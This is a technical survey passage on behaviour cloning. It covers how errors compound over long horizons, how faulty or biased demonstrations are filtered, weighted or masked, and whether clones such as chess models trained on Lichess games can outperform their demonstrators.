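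The log loss suits this analysis because the losses at the separate steps add up to the log loss of the complete run. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in reward is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrated runs and |Π| is the number of different policies the model can represent. (They assume a finite number for simplicity and extend the result to infinite sets.) T doesn't appear in the formula, but the horizon can still enter through R and |Π|.

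If a run earns one point for arriving, R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the journey. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. That is still better than quadratic growth, and it is the best possible in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task on which no method can do better, even if it can consult the expert and mistakes are easy to recover from.

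|Π| depends on whether the model shares its parameters across steps. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, uses the same parameters for every token, so log |Π| need not grow with the horizon. If the model instead learns a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to T, and quadratic growth returns when every step earns a reward. Rajaraman and colleagues had studied such models, and proved that in the worst case not even a learner that can question the expert avoids growth with T². When mistakes are recoverable, though, DAgger does improve on plain cloning for these models.

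The formula also requires that the model be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. This condition, called realizability, is the hardest to satisfy in practice.

#### Demonstrators who act at random

Many demonstrators don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and this makes cloning harder. For a deterministic demonstrator, twice as many runs halve the bound. For a random one, halving it can take four times as many, because the main term becomes proportional to

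√(σ² log |Π| / n).

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected reward. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, choosing at random adds nothing to σ², and cloning remains nearly as easy as with a deterministic demonstrator. But σ² can be as large as R². The bound still doesn't depend on the horizon when total reward is fixed, but when each step earns a reward, the number of runs needed for a given total shortfall can grow in proportion to T². If no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount, the number grows only in proportion to T. As with deterministic demonstrators, access to an expert during training doesn't improve the worst case.

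#### Tests on a walking figure and an Atari game

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure has to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The clones had the same design as their demonstrators but started from random parameters. The researchers varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most 1 at every length.

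On Walker2d, the gap between the clone and the demonstrator was about the same at all lengths. On Beamrider it shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because a longer run contains more examples. Because of the scaling, the gap is the fraction of the reward that the clone loses, and the same fraction of a longer run is a larger number of steps.

The tests meet the theory's conditions by design. The clone can represent the demonstrator exactly, and the researchers made the demonstrator deterministic by having it always take its preferred action. By contrast, a human driver may rely on things they remember or glimpse that the clone has no access to, and may drive differently from one day to the next.

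A third test comes closer to language. The demonstrator was a small transformer that had to complete strings of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order, and a second transformer learned to imitate it. The imitator did get worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming more complicated, and found that a rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity rose with length. This finding agrees with the theory but doesn't rule out other causes.

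DAgger may still help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues give an example with two steps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. Plain cloning must learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

### Models that cannot represent the demonstrator

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without realizability. Realizability often fails, for example when a small language model learns from a much stronger one, or when a robot's policy uses only the current image but the demonstrator remembered earlier ones.

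They found that errors can again grow with length, even when the model could have done well. Suppose one setting of the parameters reproduces 99.9% of texts perfectly but is badly wrong at every token of the remaining 0.1%, while another is very slightly wrong at every token of every text. Training with the log loss picks the setting with the lower average loss per token, which may be the second. This hardly matters on short texts. As texts get longer, the second setting becomes increasingly likely to make an error somewhere, while the first still fails on only one text in a thousand.

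Rohatgi and colleagues measure error over complete sequences with the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the best available policy has an error of ε², log-loss training can produce one with an error of about Tε², up to the maximum possible error. In some extreme cases, where the model can give almost no probability to the demonstrator's actions, log-loss training fails completely.

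Changing the loss has limited benefits. A modified log loss avoids the extreme failures, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token must, in the worst case, multiply the best possible error by a factor that grows in proportion to T. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator avoids this growth by comparing whole sequences, so the demonstrations do contain enough information, but it needs an impractical amount of computation. The researchers also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial growth in this factor, even for a simple family of models with fixed features.

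### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The theory of Foster and colleagues works well for chess moves and tokens, which a clone can match exactly. A clone that steers a car, though, might always come within a thousandth of a degree of the driver's angle and never match it, in which case ρ is 1 and the bound gives no information. Dividing the angles into intervals makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can grow over the run.

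Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this growth can be exponential, even in systems that look easy to control. In their examples the system is stable, so the effect of a small disturbance dies away by itself. The expert is deterministic, and her actions change smoothly with the situation. If the clone's policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts can still exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same amount of random noise to the clone's actions in every situation doesn't help.

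The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Both systems are stable if left alone. Each expert keeps her own system stable, but her way of acting would destabilise the other. The demonstrations cover only directions of movement in which the two cases look identical, so nothing in them shows which system the clone is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any simple policy that does imitate her will amplify small deviations in at least one system. Engineers who knew how the system responded to each action could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep it stable.

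The researchers describe three ways around the result:

- Action chunking means that the clone chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the new situation in between. During that time it can't react to its own errors, so a stable system has a chance to damp them.
- A diffusion policy can vary its randomness with the situation. This helps even though the expert here has only one way of acting, so that there are no competing options to represent.
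- Demonstrations can cover a wider range of situations, for instance because engineers add random disturbances while the expert is in control. If the expert keeps the system stable and the data are spread out enough, plain cloning avoids exponential growth. Pomerleau's shifted images served a similar purpose.

In a 30-step simulation of one of the hard systems, a policy cloned with the squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. But the system was stable by itself, and by the end, doing nothing or acting at random still gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

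In theory, errors can grow faster if the system is unstable, like a pole that falls over when nobody balances it. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable systems with many dimensions in which the error of a clone that learns only from recordings can double at every step, whatever kind of policy it uses. These are worst cases, however. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with the horizon, up to 500 steps.

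### Do language models have to fail on long answers?

Rohatgi and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that the build-up of errors fundamentally limits next-token prediction. In the popular version of the argument, each token has a chance e of being wrong and one wrong token spoils the answer, so an answer of T tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^T. For e = 1% and 500 tokens, that is 0.7%. Even for e = 0.1%, only about one answer in 22,000 would be right at 10,000 tokens.

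The calculation is correct, but it rests on the false premise that every token carries the same chance of a fatal error. Many mistakes aren't fatal, because a model that writes a wrong line in a calculation can correct it a few lines later. This is recoverability in the sense of Ross and colleagues. The risk also varies greatly from token to token. Much of a text is almost determined by what came before, while a few choices, such as the method for solving a problem, determine whether the answer is right. If ten tokens out of 500 each carry a 1% risk and the others carry almost none, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

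Under the conditions that Foster and colleagues state, the chance of an error anywhere in an answer depends on the number of training examples and the complexity of the model. More examples reduce this chance for answers of any length.

Part of the argument is still correct. Let eₜ be the chance of an unrecoverable mistake at token t, given that none has happened before. The probability of success is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_T), so a model must make such mistakes less often per token to stay reliable on longer answers. To get 90% of 10,000-token answers right, it can average only about one such mistake per 95,000 tokens. This matters most where mistakes are hard to undo, as when a language model controlling other software deletes a file that has no backup.

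No model can represent exactly how everyone on the web writes. The results of Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that training on the log loss may therefore favour a model that gets worse as its output gets longer, even when a model that doesn't is available. Training a model on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, is one way to expose it to the situations its mistakes create. The theorems describe worst cases, though, so they don't predict whether or how quickly a particular language model will deteriorate.

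## Biased and faulty demonstrations

The bounds on compounding error compare a clone with its demonstrator, so they guarantee little if the demonstrator is bad at the task. For example, a perfect clone of a careless driver also drives carelessly. Most large demonstration logs contain some bad behaviour, and the effect depends on the kind of bad behaviour.

### How demonstrations go wrong

Random slips differ from one demonstration to the next. An unsteady operator might move a robot arm slightly too far left in one run and slightly too far right in another. With enough data, these slips cancel out in a clone trained with squared error. A clone trained with log loss reproduces them unless it always takes its most likely action.

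Other faults don't cancel out. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared the two kinds on a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi trained each clone on 150 demonstrations, 40% of them spoiled. When the faults were shaking, detours and runs cut off halfway, the clone succeeded 55.3% of the time, against 72.0% with clean data. When the fault was that the arm opened its gripper too early and dropped the object, the clone succeeded 36.0% of the time, against 62.7% with clean data. Both clean figures come from 150 faultless demonstrations, so the difference of about nine points between them gives an idea of the noise in these results.

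An error that most demonstrators share is harder to notice, because the log contains few examples of the right action. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, studied the delay caused by reaction time, which affects everybody. A player who sees an enemy presses the button a fraction of a second later, so the log pairs the press with a later frame than the one that prompted it. Adding more players or choosing the most likely action doesn't remove this delay. Moving every recorded action five frames (83 milliseconds) earlier clearly raised scores in three of five Atari games. A two-frame shift worked better for recordings in which the game had waited for the player. The correction relies on a fact about human reflexes that can't be learned from the recorded pairs alone.

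Even correct demonstrations may leave out situations that the clone will meet. The log loss does not directly constrain what the clone does in those situations, so its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from the demonstrated ones.

Engineers can create such gaps themselves when they choose which runs to keep. Suppose demonstrators record equal numbers of easy and hard cases, and succeed in 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the engineers keep only the successful runs, hard cases fall from half of the data to a tenth.

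### One careless demonstrator in ten

Mixed skill among demonstrators has a less obvious effect. Suppose ten people each demonstrate a 20-step task the same number of times. Nine never make a mistake, and the tenth gets every step wrong. Then 90% of the recorded runs have no mistakes, and at each step 10% of the recorded actions are wrong.

A clone that sees only the current step learns to err on it with probability 0.1. If it samples independently at each step, the probability of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

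The clone and the people it copies both average two wrong actions per run. The people's mistakes all fall in a tenth of their runs, but the clone makes mistakes in nearly all of its runs because it, in effect, switches to a randomly chosen demonstrator at every step.

A clone whose input includes its own earlier actions can avoid this. A correct first action matches only the careful demonstrators, so the clone with the lowest log loss continues as they did after a correct first action and as the careless one did after a wrong one. It therefore produces a clean run 90% of the time. The history also helps if the careless person errs at random on half of the steps. A clone without history would then complete 36% of runs cleanly, compared with 90% for one with history, because after five correct actions the probability that they came from the careless demonstrator has already fallen from 10%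 to 0.35%.

However, consistency can be a disadvantage. If a run fails only when more than half of its actions are wrong, the clone without history fails less than once in a million runs, while the clone with history fails once in ten. History can also cause causal confusion, which is why Kanervisto and colleagues left it out.

### What the recorded pairs cannot show

Two towns could have identical logs, each with a hundred left turns and a hundred right turns at a junction, even though the office is on the left in one town and on the right in the other. Training would then produce the same clone in both towns, and half of its turns would be wrong.

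Behaviour cloning cannot use incorrect data in the sense that no method given only situation-action pairs can learn from them which actions were mistakes. Ordinary training on imperfect data therefore teaches a robot to imitate people's errors, as *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out.

The missing information must come from another source, such as a score, a label or an assumption. One possible assumption is that most of the data is right. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an existing method that relies on this assumption and gives more weight to the behaviour that dominates the log. The method can suppress the careless demonstrator's behaviour in the example, but it would reinforce an error that most demonstrators make.

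Wrong demonstrations can still be useful. A failed run may contain good steps, and a mistake that is labelled as one is informative. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on records of a stronger model repairing software. When they added about 4,000 failed runs that still correctly showed which file needed repair, the share of test problems solved rose from 41.0% to 42.2%.

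### Filtering

Filtering only adds a decision about whether to keep each run. This is easy in games, where the score measures how well a run went. Kanervisto and colleagues trained clones on all the recorded games of five Atari titles, then on only the best half and the best 5%. In Q\*bert, a clone trained on all 1,136 games did barely better than random button-pressing. A clone trained on only the best 57 closed more than 20% of the gap between random play and strong human players.

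In Space Invaders, the researchers' clone trained on the two best games scored 193 points, and one trained on all 905 games, with about 200 times as many frames, scored 190. This result is less impressive than it looks, because random play scores 159, so neither clone had learned much. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clone trained on all the games scored 774 points, and the one trained on the two best scored 515. In Q\*bert, results dropped sharply when the researchers used fewer games than the top 5%.

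The variety of demonstrations can matter as much as the demonstrators' skill. Kanervisto and colleagues also recorded three people playing two versions of the shooting game Doom. In a simple task of collecting medical kits, a clone trained on one player's games did slightly better than a clone trained on all three players' games. In a fight with many kinds of enemies and weapons, the clone trained on all three did best. A high score also does not guarantee a good demonstration. All three players got the highest possible score in every recorded game of the simple task, yet the clones' average scores ranged from 4 to 11 depending on whose games they had learned from. The researchers suspect that differences in playing style caused this variation.

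Many robot logs contain no score finer than success or failure, so engineers use substitutes such as how smoothly the arm moved. Bedi tested seven of these measures. When the spoiled demonstrations were ones in which the arm dropped the object, none of the five measures that looked only at the arm's commands clearly helped, partly because Bedi had deliberately chosen a fault that the commands would not reveal. Filtering by smoothness gave 27.3% success, compared with 36.0% for no filtering, although this difference could be chance. The best measure compared the path of each run, including where the arm and object went, with the most similar other runs. It raised success to 48.0%, well short of the 62.7% that perfect filtering achieved.

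A measure can also be good at finding faults without improving the clone much. Given one clean and one spoiled demonstration, the best measure ranked the clean one higher 86% of the time. A measure that compared each demonstration with the average behaviour in the dataset did so 76% of the time, but the clone trained on its selection succeeded in only 37.3% of runs. The clone's performance also depends on which clean demonstrations the filter discards.

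Smoothness worked better in *Learning from the Best* (2026), where selecting the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations gave a 16% higher success rate on a simulated task called Transport. The two results are compatible because measuring smoothness can identify hesitant operators, who tend to move jerkily, but can miss errors such as dropping an object during a smooth movement.

A more direct approach is to estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than methods that score the recorded situations and actions. Selecting single situation-action pairs this way gave many near-duplicates and poor coverage of other situations, so the researchers selected whole runs instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also selects demonstrations by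 their influence on the policy's success, and reports that choosing them by intuitive quality measures sometimes worked worse than choosing them at random.

### Weighting

A filter discards the good parts of a bad run along with the rest. Weighting is more flexible because it gives each recorded action a weight wᵢ, and training minimises

L_w(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

If all actions of the same kind in a situation have the same weight w(a), the best clone gives action a the probability

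q(a) = p(a) w(a) / Σ_b p(b) w(b),

where p(a) is again how often the demonstrators chose it. Suppose 60% of them choose a wrong action. If the right action has a weight of 1 and the wrong one 0.1, the clone chooses correctly with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06), or 87%. Good weights can therefore overrule a majority, which unweighted cloning can't do. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

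The difficulty is finding good weights. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, trained a model to estimate from camera images how close a robot was to finishing its task. For each short stretch of actions they calculated the gain in estimated progress, r, and set the weight to

w = (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, limited to between 0 and 1,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains across the dataset. An average stretch gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations worse gets zero.

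Models of this kind usually learn that progress rises steadily through a successful run, so they miss fumbles that the operator later corrected. Qin and colleagues had people mark when each correction began, then trained the model to rate the situation at that moment as worse than those shortly before and after.

In tests on a real robot arm, with four tasks and 20 trials per task, unweighted cloning succeeded 41% of the time on average. Weights from an ordinary progress model raised this to 63%, and weights from the model that learned from corrections raised it to 80%. For opening a drawer, the hardest task, the success rates were 10%, 40% and 60%. On separate test recordings in which people had labelled the bad actions, the ordinary model gave those actions an average weight of 0.54, and the correction-trained model gave them 0.11. A correction that restores progress keeps a high weight,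 so the clone can still learn how to recover. The method assumes that every retry follows a mistake and improves matters, which isn't true of exploratory or unsuccessful retries.

Other methods weight actions by how much they resemble a small set of expert runs, but these methods can perform very poorly. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. DWBC trains a classifier to distinguish expert data from the rest, and DemoDICE favours situations and actions that are common in the expert data. In a simulated task where a robot pushes two blocks into two zones, and several strategies work, DemoDICE succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 34.4% for plain cloning of the expert runs alone.

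Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when the supposed expert set contains poor data. They used rules to select promising stretches from a mixed log, and stricter rules gave a purer selection. The table shows success rates in a task where a robot sweeps a block sideways.

| Share of the "expert" set that really came from experts | Plain cloning | DWBC | DemoDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 53.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
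| 33.6% | 65.3% | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| 51.9% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| 84.3% | 94.7% | 84.0% | 80.7% |

Weighting helped when the expert set was impure but hurt when it was nearly pure. Each figure averages only three training runs, with a spread of eight points in some cases, so the smaller differences mean little. In a second task, placing a lid on a box, plain cloning improved from 50.0% to 87.3% as the expert share rose from 32.9% to 68.4%, but didn't improve further when the share reached 86.8%. The strictest selection may have reduced coverage enough to offset the gain in purity.

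### Conditioning on quality

Engineers can label demonstrations by quality instead of removing or discounting the poor ones. The policy becomes π(a | s, z), where z is the run's quality label, and after training they set z to its best value. The ratings given to chess clones work this way. If the ten demonstrators' runs were labelled "careful" or "careless", a clone given the label "careful" would complete every run cleanly, even without seeing its history. It could still learn from the careless runs whatever the two groups had in common.

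The label may simply record whether a run succeeded. Bayes' rule then gives the clone's policy as

π(a | s, success) = p(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between method A, which succeeds 80% of the time, and method B, which succeeds 40% of the time. A clone conditioned on success chooses A two-thirds of the time, which raises the success rate from 60% to 67%. Always choosing A would raise it to 80%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that conditioning on success is a cautious way to improve a policy, as long as "success" matches the real goal. If the choice of action barely affects the outcome, the policy hardly changes.

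Asking a clone for a high score instead of success can backfire when luck affects the result. Suppose a safe bet always wins $1, while a gamble wins $5 one time in ten and loses $5 otherwise. All the recorded runs that won $5 were gambles, so a clone asked for $5 always gambles and loses $4 on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a gambling example to show that this happens even with unlimited data. A different problem arises when the clone is asked for a higher score than any demonstrator achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't determine what the clone does with a request unlike any in the data.

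### Leaving mistakes out of the loss

Masking keeps a faulty step in the record but doesn't train the clone to predict it. If δₜ is 0 for a faulty step and 1 for any other, the loss for a run becomes

−Σₜ δₜ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that happened before step t, including the mistakes. The clone therefore learns how the demonstrator responded to a mistake without learning to make it. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) uses this loss for language models that carry out tasks over many steps.

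Tao and colleagues used masking in their software repair study because runs that end in a correct repair often include failed commands. They identified faulty steps by searching for error messages, but did not count errors from reproducing the bug or running tests, since a good programmer may want to see a test fail at that point. Without masking, the share of problems solved fell from 42.2% to 40.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 52.6% to 50.4% for one with 32 billion.

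The method depends on finding the mistakes. A mistyped file name produces an error message, but a badly chosen fix may run without one, and the model then learns it like any other step.

### Rankings and rewards

It is often easier to say which of two runs was better than to give either a score. A common way to learn from such comparisons is to fit a reward function R so that

P(run 1 is better than run 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))),

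where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives the two runs. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy on this reward. Qin and colleagues used similar comparisons to learn their estimates of progress. When they replaced the comparisons with target numbers that dipped around each mistake, the model became much worse at recognising mistakes. It had rated the situation before a mistake above the mistake itself in 74% of cases, and this fell to 49%.

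*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) produces a ranking without human judgments. The method clones the demonstrations, runs the clone with random actions mixed in at increasing rates, and ranks the less random runs higher. This assumes that randomness makes performance worse. If the original clone is no better than chance, the ranking carries no information about quality. Even when the ranking is right, the reward fitted to it may favour something that only correlates with quality, such as steady movement.

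Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn from a fixed log, without trying new actions. One version, called implicit Q-learning, trains its policy by weighted cloning with

w = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward after taking action a in situation s, V(s) is a reference value for that situation, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. With β = 0, all the weights equal 1 and the method becomes plain cloning. With β = 3, an action worth 0.5 more than the reference value gets about 20 times the weight of one worth 0.5 less. Because Q includes later rewards, a good series of actions can receive a high weight even in a mediocre run.

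In *SynIL*, Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) applied this to recordings of six people with different levels of skill controlling a simulated robot arm. They had no quality labels, so they based the reward on how well a few patterns of coordinated movement could describe each stretch of a recording, assuming that skilled movement is more coordinated. Success rose from 56.7% with plain cloning to 94.0% in a task called Can, and from 24.0% to 49.3% in a harder one called Square. When the only reward was a point at the end of a successful run, the same learning method reached 67.3% in Can but 16.7% in Square, which is below plain cloning.

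The assumption about coordination can fail, since someone may repeat the same mistake with perfect coordination, and a successful recovery may look untidy. Tanaka and colleagues also tuned their measure using true rewards from other simulated tasks, so the method still partly depends on such rewards.

Offline reinforcement learning can overestimate the value of actions that the log rarely or never contains. CQL, a method designed to counter this, succeeded only 4.0% of the time in Yang and colleagues' sweeping task, compared with 76.0% for a clone of the expert runs. CQL's rewards came from automatically generated descriptions of each action, so poor rewards may also have contributed to its low success rate. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), however, found that offline reinforcement learning could outperform even a clone of experts when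 it had sufficiently varied data from poor demonstrators, especially on long tasks.

### Emergencies missing from the training data

All these remedies involve judging existing demonstrations, so they can't supply cases that nobody recorded. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied such a gap by removing rare emergencies from a medical language model's fine-tuning data.

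The model had to assess simulated patients with chest or abdominal complaints. It could ask about 18 findings, one at a time, and had at most 12 turns to ask questions and then choose one of five actions, including emergency treatment. It was scored on how well the action suited the patient's hidden condition, and lost 0.03 for each question. Because the researchers had written the simulator, they could calculate the best sequence of questions for every case and use these sequences as demonstrations. The demonstrations were therefore correct, and were biased only in which cases they covered.

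When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example, the fine-tuned model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model chose it in 21% of sampled runs. This second model looked good on average, scoring +0.337 over 200 test patients, but it scored −0.285 on the 14 who were high-risk. For comparison, the best procedure in one high-risk case earns +0.83.

Emergencies were so rare that the failure barely affected the average. Based on these figures, the other 186 patients averaged about +0.38, so the high-risk group lowered the overall score by less than 0.05. A developer who checked only the average would have had little reason to look further.

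The model could still produce the right behaviour. For each high-risk patient, at least one of twelve sampled runs came within 0.03 of the best possible score, although a typical run was poor. Murphy and Saenz then tried two forms of reinforcement learning to make the good runs more common. The first raised the high-risk score to +0.092, but the share of high-risk patients with at least one good run in twelve fell from 100% to 14%. With the second, the score reached +0.040, the share fell to 36%, and the model asked all patients more questions. Both methods made the worst outcomes less frequent without restoring the careful procedure.

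The evidence is limited because the patients were artificial, only 14 were high-risk, and the researchers trained each model once. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained on all the high-risk examples, so it doesn't show how much of the poor score came from removing some of them and how much from their already being rare. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding targeted examples of the missing cases, or sampling the rare ones more often, before reinforcement learning. Sampling more often is a form of weighting, and it can help only if some examples remain.

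## Whether a clone can outperform its demonstrators

Filtering, weighting and quality labels improve a clone by adding information about which actions were good. Plain cloning lacks this information, so many people conclude that it can't produce a policy better than the ones it copies. A short proof supports this conclusion, but its premises often don't hold for real clones.

### The ceiling argument

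Suppose k demonstrators have policies f₁, …, f_k and contribute equally to the log in every situation. The clone with the lowest log loss then gives each action the average of their probabilities,

f̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(a | s).

Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, and let R(f) be the average reward that policy f earns over some set of test situations. In each situation the expected reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

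R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If three demonstrators choose correctly 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, their clone chooses correctly 60% of the time, which is better than the worst demonstrator but worse than the best.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a clone earning a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. Its Proposition 1 shows that this is impossible under certain assumptions, whatever the reward function. The proposition assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy, so more demonstrations or a larger network would not help. It also makes three more restrictive assumptions: all the demonstrators meet the same situations equally often, every test situation could have occurred in training, and the clone samples at temperature 1.

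The proof also covers only single decisions in a fixed set of situations. Over a whole run, a clone's score can differ from its demonstrators' average. Suppose passing an exam requires two right answers. Ann always gets only the first question right and Ben only the second, so both always fail. A clone of both that sees one question at a time answers each correctly half the time, so it passes a quarter of the time, even at temperature 1. But a clone that also sees its own first answer gives the second answer that the same person would have given, so it always fails.

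When the input includes the full history, as it does for a language model, the clone's probability of producing any complete run is the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so the ceiling on its performance applies again.

### Low temperature as a vote

At a low temperature, the clone picks the action with the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. Suppose every demonstrator plays the right move 40% of the time in every position. In one case, the errors are spread evenly over six wrong moves, so each is played 10% of the time. In the other, all the errors are the same wrong move, which is played 60% of the time. The table shows how often the clone plays the right move in each case.

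| Sampling temperature | Errors spread over six moves | Errors all on one move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same change in temperature makes the clone better than every demonstrator in the first case and worse than all of them in the second. The right move needs more support than any single wrong move, but not a majority. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind wouldn't change either result, because the percentages would stay the same.

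The result also depends on which players make up the 40% who are right. If the same two players in five are right in every position, the clone can only equal them. The clone outperforms every demonstrator only when each of them is sometimes wrong.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a clone outperforms its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would also do so by always taking its most likely action. In one of the two cases they give where this happens, a single demonstrator knows the best action but sometimes picks at random from all the actions. If there are ten actions and the demonstrator picks at random 90% of the time, it takes the best action 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. The best action is still the most likely one, so a clone sampled at a low enough temperature almost always takes it.

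In the other case, each demonstrator is a specialist who is perfect on one part of the task and guesses at random elsewhere. With five specialists, five equal parts and ten possible actions, each specialist is right 28% of the time overall, and so is a clone sampled at temperature 1. At a low temperature the clone scores 100%, because the correct action is the most common one in every part. One specialist always chooses it, while the other four spread their guesses across all ten actions.

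### The chess test

To test this with human demonstrators, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three language models of 50 million parameters on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, are named after the highest player rating in their training data. Each learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. They received no ratings, rules or picture of the board, and could write illegal moves. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

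The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings they had estimated from games against Maia. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1000 model was therefore about 500 points stronger than anyone it had learned from, a lead that corresponds to winning about 95% of the points in a match. Neither model outperformed its sources at temperature 1, and the 1500 model did not outperform its own sources at any temperature.

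To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games by the 1000 model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that Stockfish rated best rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, as one would expect if weak players often play reasonably and then lose with one blunder.

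A rating earned against engines may differ somewhat from one earned against people, which weakens the comparison. The difference could matter for the 1300 model, which led by about 200 points, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 500.

Maia provides less controlled evidence in the same direction. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above the rating range it learned from. They liken playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. An undated Lichess page shows the Maia 1100 bot rated 1582 in slow games, although ratings at different speeds are not directly comparable.

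In live games that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues ran, the Maia network trained on games by 1900-rated players achieved a performance rating of 2138 against opponents rated about 2500.

Clones of strong players do worse. When Allie always played its likeliest move, with its rating set to 2500, it performed at only 2260 against 2500-rated opponents, and it lost 75% of its games against players above 2400. Choosing the likeliest move works like a vote among the demonstrators, which can remove slips but can't supply calculation that the network doesn't do. At that level, the missing calculation seems to hurt play more than the vote helps it.

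Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a newer clone on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. It scored 1837 against a weakened Stockfish when it always played its most likely move. A version trained further on games between players rated 2200 or more scored 1890. Both scores are on Stockfish's own strength scale, which Badanin notes is not a Lichess rating, so they don't show whether the clone is better or worse than the people in its data.

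### Why the 1500 model failed to improve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player behaves like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't behave like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If so, voting would remove many of the weaker players' mistakes but few of the stronger players' mistakes.

They tested this by measuring how much players disagree. For a position with m legal moves, the measure is

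−Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂ m,

which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. A 60/30/10 split among 30 legal moves scores 0.26. The researchers averaged this over roughly 3,000 positions from each training set, using only positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Disagreement was highest in the games limited to 1000, lower in those limited to 1300 and lowest in those limited to 1500.

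This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. There are only three training sets, and the frequent positions come mainly from openings and endings. The measure also doesn't account for move quality. A 60/40 split gets the same score whether 60% of players are right or 60% are wrong, but a majority vote improves play in the first case and worsens it in the second.

Research on group forecasts makes the same distinction. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates. It also finds ample evidence that groups are more accurate than their average member, but only some evidence that they are more accurate than their best members, which is the comparison that matters for transcendence.

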